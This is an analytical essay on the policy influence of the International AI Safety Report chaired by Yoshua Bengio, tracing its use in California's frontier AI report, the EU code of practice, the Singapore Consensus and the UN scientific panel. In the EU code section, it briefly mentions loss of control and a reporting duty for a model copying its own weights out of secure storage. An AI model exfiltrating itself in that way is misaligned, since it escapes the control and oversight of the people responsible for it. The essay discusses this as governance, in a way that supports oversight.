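*Advocacy*, an interview study of 47 climate scientists, distinguishes scientists' fear of losing the public's trust from their fear that colleagues will doubt their ability to produce objective knowledge. Losing colleagues' trust could have been worse for Bengio, because he needed specialists to work for him.

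The lists of contributors show no sign that Bengio's advocacy biased the report or cost it trust. All 16 writers of the Interim Report returned for the 2025 Report, as did 25 of the 26 senior advisers. The exception, Paul Christiano, had joined the US AI Safety Institute. In the eight months between the two editions, Bengio had published his essay against the sceptics, campaigned for the Californian bill and signed another international appeal for controls on AI. People who thought he was misusing their work could have left quietly. The project's prestige was a reason to stay, but Narayanan, for one, hardly needed it.

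Governments' participation was just as steady over those months. No country withdrew, and of the 32 original seats on the panel, only Kenya's and the UK's changed occupants. The United States was missing from the list later, after its government had changed, but no reason was published, so its absence cannot count as evidence against Bengio's campaigning in particular.

Bengio's later appointment at the United Nations also suggests that his advocacy did not cost him trust. By July 2026 he was co-chairing its scientific panel on AI, after nearly three years of petitions, letters and open disagreement with sceptics. According to Mila, Secretary-General António Guterres said at the launch of the panel's preliminary report that the scientific data was now available and leaders could no longer claim otherwise. However, Guterres had already put Bengio on an advisory board in 2023, so his confidence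 is weak evidence of what less sympathetic governments thought. Those governments also had no pressing reason to complain about the chair, since the International AI Safety Report did not oblige them to do anything.

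## Did the report change what governments did?

The International AI Safety Report gave policy advisers a shared vocabulary and a summary of the evidence, but no government has clearly adopted a rule because of it. California's expert advisers relied on it heavily. The experts who drafted the EU's code for advanced AI did not cite it, although Yoshua Bengio was one of them. The United States declined to back the 2026 Report, while the other governments continued their support. The United Nations set up its own scientific panel, which Bengio now co-chairs.

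A citation shows that somebody read the report and found it useful, though they might have reached the same policy without it. Keeping an expert on the advisory panel shows that a government is willing to be associated with the report, but this takes very little effort. An institution that resembles the report may have been modeled on it, or both may come from an older idea.

### California's expert report

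In September 2024, the month he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three experts how California should govern generative AI. One was Fei-Fei Li, whose criticism of the bill Bengio had answered in Fortune. Another was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had co-written the 2023 proposal for an international panel on AI safety.

Their team published its findings on 17 June 2025. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, wrote that they "build directly upon" Bengio's 2025 Report, which they called a "high-quality international effort to forge expert consensus". They took several things from it:

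- a definition of artificial general intelligence, as a possible future AI that matches or beats people at nearly all mental tasks
- the division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks
- the distinction between harms with established evidence, such as scams and biased systems, and risks with growing but uncertain evidence, such as AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control
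- the finding that experts disagree on whether capabilities will advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly
- the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may choose useless measures, while those who wait for proof may act too late

The evidence dilemma mattered most, because Bommasani and colleagues drew a policy conclusion from it. They reasoned that governments that lack evidence should favour measures that produce it. Governments could require developers to publish information about their safety practices, protect whistleblowers, give outside researchers access to models and collect reports of harm after release. Bengio's writers could describe the dilemma but could not recommend a way out. The Californian team adopted their description and added recommendations, which is probably the best use anyone could make of a report that has none.

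Bommasani and colleagues also added material of their own, advising policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, which Sayash Kapoor had stressed in his work on the 2025 Report. Less than five months after publication, the 2025 Report was already too old to use alone, so they also cited newer disclosures from AI companies. These included Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to add safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

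An effect on legislation is harder to show. California's Senate passed SB 53, a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, on 28 May 2025, and New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act on 12 June, according to Inside Global Tech (2025), a law-firm blog. Both votes came before the final California Report, though legislators could have read the draft published in March, and California's lower house could still amend SB 53. But Scott Wiener, who introduced SB 53, had introduced an earlier AI bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before Bengio's first report came out, so he did not need the report to persuade him that AI required legislation.

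### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places special duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. A company can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that it complies. The European Commission says the code's chapter on safety and security is relevant only to a "small number of providers". These include the companies whose models the International AI Safety Report assesses.

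Bengio chaired one of the three working groups that wrote this chapter, and Daniel Privitera, lead writer of the Interim Report, was one of his vice-chairs. In a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs and vice-chairs said the Commission had appointed them nine months before they finished. The final text is dated July 2025, so Bengio must have taken the job in about October 2024, when his writers were still preparing the 2025 Report.

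*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) made loss of control one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The others are large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A signatory must define levels of each risk in advance and describe the safeguards each level would require. It may continue to develop or sell a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, and it must usually bring in outside evaluators. If a model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the signatory must report it within two days of learning of the model's involvement. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage.

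These duties closely resemble the demands in the 2023 paper Bengio co-wrote, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and proof that risks are acceptable. Samwald and colleagues also recognised the "important role of the Precautionary Principle", which the Interim Report had invoked in its conclusion.

Yet they never named the International AI Safety Report, although they named other work, including a RAND report on protecting model weights. They also listed the international network of AI safety institutes as one possible source of information about risks. They wrote that they had chosen the four risks "taking into account international approaches", which could include Bengio's report among many other things. Bengio could also have used what he learned from the report he chaired without citing it.

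The code therefore shows that Bengio influenced regulation as a drafter, but it doesn't show that the report influenced regulation. This chapter may have had more effect on AI companies' obligations than anything else he worked on as chair.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore did more than any other government outside the UK to organise work around the report. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 participants from 11 countries to agree on priorities for AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) states that it "builds on" Bengio's report. It adopts the report's definition of general-purpose AI and, inspired by the report, sorts research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release.

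They also described the report as "backed by 33 governments". Its panel then had nominees from 30 countries and three international organisations (the EU, the OECD and the UN), which they apparently counted as governments.

After a second meeting in May 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) described the new edition as an "agenda-focused complement" to the International AI Safety Report. Contributors came from 13 countries and included staff from OpenAI, Huawei, Alibaba and government safety institutes in the UK, Japan and South Korea. They added a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

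Bengio and colleagues came closer to policy than the report's rules allowed, although they said that this was "not a policy document". They sorted research priorities by policy area and argued that better methods would not be enough without "stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms" for developers.

People connected with the report helped to produce all of these documents.

| Document | Bengio's part | Others connected with the report |
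|---|---|---|
| California Report, June 2025 | Reviewed the draft | Both lead writers, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, later joined the Writing Group for the 2026 Report |
| EU code, July 2025 | Chaired a working group | Privitera, and Marietje Schaake, a senior adviser to the 2026 Report |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Sat on the planning committee | Sören Mindermann, the Interim Report's scientific lead, helped to coordinate the writing |
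| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Sat on the steering committee | Mindermann was a lead writer, and Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the 2026 Report, contributed |

This overlap weakens the citations as evidence, because several influential documents may all come from one circle of experts who read and cite each other. But ideas often reach governments through such circles. The report helped the specialists in Kingdon's policy stream start from the same account of the evidence, whether or not ministers had read it.

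### The American withdrawal

The United States is the only country from the 2024 Expert Advisory Panel that is missing from the 2026 Report's list (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Bengio said in February 2026 that the United States had given feedback on earlier versions of the Report but declined to sign the final one.

Signing committed a government to very little, because the disclaimer already separated the report from the views of the governments behind it. A government that disliked a particular passage might have asked for a dissenting note, as Ireland's expert did in 2024, if the procedure for the 2026 edition still allowed it. Because the commitment was so small, the US refusal suggests that Washington wanted some distance from the project as a whole.

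The US Department of Commerce, whose officials had sat on the panel, did not explain the refusal when a journalist asked. The refusal fits JD Vance's speech in Paris and a wider retreat, since the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before. If American officials objected to Bengio personally, they had a new reason, because he had just helped write part of the European regulation that Vance had attacked. But nobody in the administration is on record as saying so.

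The loss of the US government's support was partly symbolic, because the report kept its access to American expertise. Many of the writers still worked at American universities, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed drafts. But the US government has more power over those companies than any other government. Bengio said that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better".

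China's place on the list helped to keep the report from looking like a Western project. But China nominates an expert and has made no public commitment to act on the findings, so its participation is no better evidence of the report's influence on governments than any other country's. The UK's support is stronger evidence because its AI Security Institute supplied nine of the Secretariat's staff for the 2026 Report, up from eight a year earlier. Mila supplied five, up from two.

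### A warmer welcome in India

India received the report more warmly than France had, at least formally. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, wrote one of the forewords to the 2026 Report. He called safety and security "critical priorities" and singled out the "if-then" safety commitments that Bengio and his co-authors had recommended in 2023. By 2026, 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks, so the report could describe the practice without recommending it.

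Vaishnaw also linked safety to "fair access to compute and data", meaning the computing power and information that richer countries have plenty of. Like South Korea's science minister before the Seoul summit, he endorsed the report and added his own country's concerns.

Bengio discussed the findings in an hour-long session at the AI Impact Summit on 20 February 2026. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) provides an automated transcript and summary. Most of the people on stage already had ties to the report. Alondra Nelson and the moderator, Lee Tiedrich, had been senior advisers, and Adam Beaumont directed the British institute that provided most of the Secretariat. The exception was Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development.

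Teo used aviation to explain why a small country that builds no frontier models would care about AI safety. Singapore does not make aircraft, she said, but it could not run a major airport without worrying about how others build and maintain them. She said policymakers should use their understanding of safety to create "operable guardrails", usually standards and laws, but warned that badly targeted rules could give citizens "a false promise" of protection.

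Her example was a law Singapore had introduced the year before, which requires online services to remove harmful images once someone notifies them. She linked it to the kind of misuse Bengio had just described but did not say that his report had prompted it. This was the closest the session came to connecting the report with a law.

Bengio and Nelson both saw a missing step between scientific evidence and legislation, according to Digital Watch. Bengio suggested that scientists could set out possible policies and their likely consequences without choosing one. This is almost exactly what Pielke means by an honest broker. Listing policy options would make the report more useful to ministers like Teo, but would also give the chair more chances to influence them through his choice of options.

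### What did the UN copy?

Like Bengio's team, the experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI review existing research, publish every year and make no policy recommendations. They can also issue short briefs between annual reports, much as his team published two Key Updates in 2025.

According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, however, the idea for the UN's panel came from the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, whose members António Guterres had announced on the day of Rishi Sunak's speech in October 2023. Governments adopted the idea in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, in September 2024. The General Assembly created the panel by consensus on 26 August 2025. The UN and the UK had therefore pursued the idea of an IPCC for AI in parallel for almost two years.

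The UN calls its panel the first global scientific body devoted to AI and contrasts it with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives." If that phrase was meant to criticize Bengio's report, it was unfair, because the report was already in its second edition.

Negotiators disagreed most about the role of governments. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts, wrote Tony Oweke in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence, he wrote. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Everyone agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance, but the United Nations' *Panel Members* shows that four of the 40 experts have their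 main jobs at large American technology firms (Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce).

During the negotiations, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested giving governments much more power. The UN rejected most of this in favour of an arrangement closer to Bengio's.

| | Bengio's 2026 Report | Proposal by Morse and colleagues | UN panel |
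|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The chair chose the writers, and governments nominated advisers | The Secretary-General proposes 15 to 20, and a council of 40 states approves them | The Secretary-General proposed 40, and the General Assembly appointed them |
| Control over the text | The writing team, led by the chair | The council can amend it and must approve it | The panel, with no UN review or approval |
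| Ties to companies | Companies review drafts | None for the main committee, and up to three experts with such ties in each working group | Members may work for companies but must disclose their interests |
| Scope | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Capabilities, risks, impacts, access and development goals | Opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI |

Bengio's report may have encouraged governments to choose this design, because it showed that scientists could produce an international assessment quickly without a line-by-line negotiation. But Oweke compares the panel with the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart and does not mention Bengio's report. Negotiators who wanted annual reports on a fast-moving technology would have had good reason to avoid the IPCC's slow procedure anyway.

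The UN panel's influence on the Report is easier to see than the reverse. In his foreword to the 2026 Report, Bengio wrote that he had narrowed its scope partly to complement the panel. Pouget and colleagues had recommended a similar division of labour in 2024. This division has left at least one gap so far. The 2026 Report stopped covering the environment, and according to Mila, the UN's experts then found the evidence on AI's environmental footprint too uneven for firm conclusions.

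### Why did the panel elect Bengio?

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN panel. Guterres proposed 40 of them, including Bengio, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The 2026 Report had come out a month earlier.

His fame helped. The United Nations introduces him by his posts and his Turing Award, and adds his citation record in its list of members, but doesn't mention the International AI Safety Report in either place. Guterres also knew Bengio already, having put him on an advisory board in 2023.

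The report probably mattered more to the members who voted. Many of the 40 were distinguished scientists, but few had probably led an international assessment for dozens of governments and finished it on time. According to Oweke, most were unfamiliar with UN politics and procedure. Two members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, had advised Bengio on the 2026 Report and knew how he worked.

At a UN session in India on 20 February, the moderator introduced Bengio by citing both his UN advisory work and his leadership of the report, as recorded in Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026). Bengio replied that the new panel and the report were both attempts at a "synthesis of science" that could give political debate a shared basis.

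The appointment reflects both his fame and the report. Fame perhaps mattered more in getting him a seat, and the report in making him chair. The appointment is good evidence that other experts thought he could do the job, but it does not show that governments had changed any policy because of his earlier work.

Bengio has less power at the UN than he had under the UK, which gave him the final word on everything. He now shares the chair and answers to the colleagues who elected him. But he has more say over the rules. The UK had supplied 33 paragraphs of them, whereas the UN's founding resolution was so vague about procedure, Oweke wrote, that the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to devise the rules themselves. Ressa's presence also broadens the leadership, since she is known for her work on press freedom and disinformation, subjects that Bengio's critics thought he neglected.

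The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and presented it to governments in Geneva the following week. According to Mila, one of its central findings was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The panel also concluded that policymakers cannot govern what they do not understand. Bengio had told Hemmadi nearly the same thing the day after his appointment in 2023.

### Will there be a third edition?

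Bengio told the session in India that he was "committed to continue supporting such reporting", which does not necessarily mean he offered to chair again. At least one lead writer, Clare, was still with the project in July 2026, when the new Singapore Consensus listed Clare's affiliation as the International AI Safety Report.

A third edition would appear in early 2027 if it followed the timetable of the first two. The UN panel's next annual report is due for a meeting in New York that May. Governments would then receive two assessments of AI within months of each other, possibly under the same chair, and might reasonably ask why they need both. The UK offered in 2025 to run the Secretariat only until governments agreed on a permanent home for the report, and the UN is an obvious candidate.

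There is a fair case for keeping the UN panel and Bengio's report separate. The UN panel has to cover all non-military AI with 40 people who meet mostly online, while Bengio's writers can spend a whole report on the most capable systems. A report outside the UN is also less exposed to disputes among UN member states. But separate reports would be more useful if different people led them, because the second would then be a better check on the first.

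The project has changed its senior writers but has never had to replace Bengio. Clare and Carina Prunkl led the writing of the 2026 Report, while Privitera and Mindermann served only as advisers during its planning and then as consultants.
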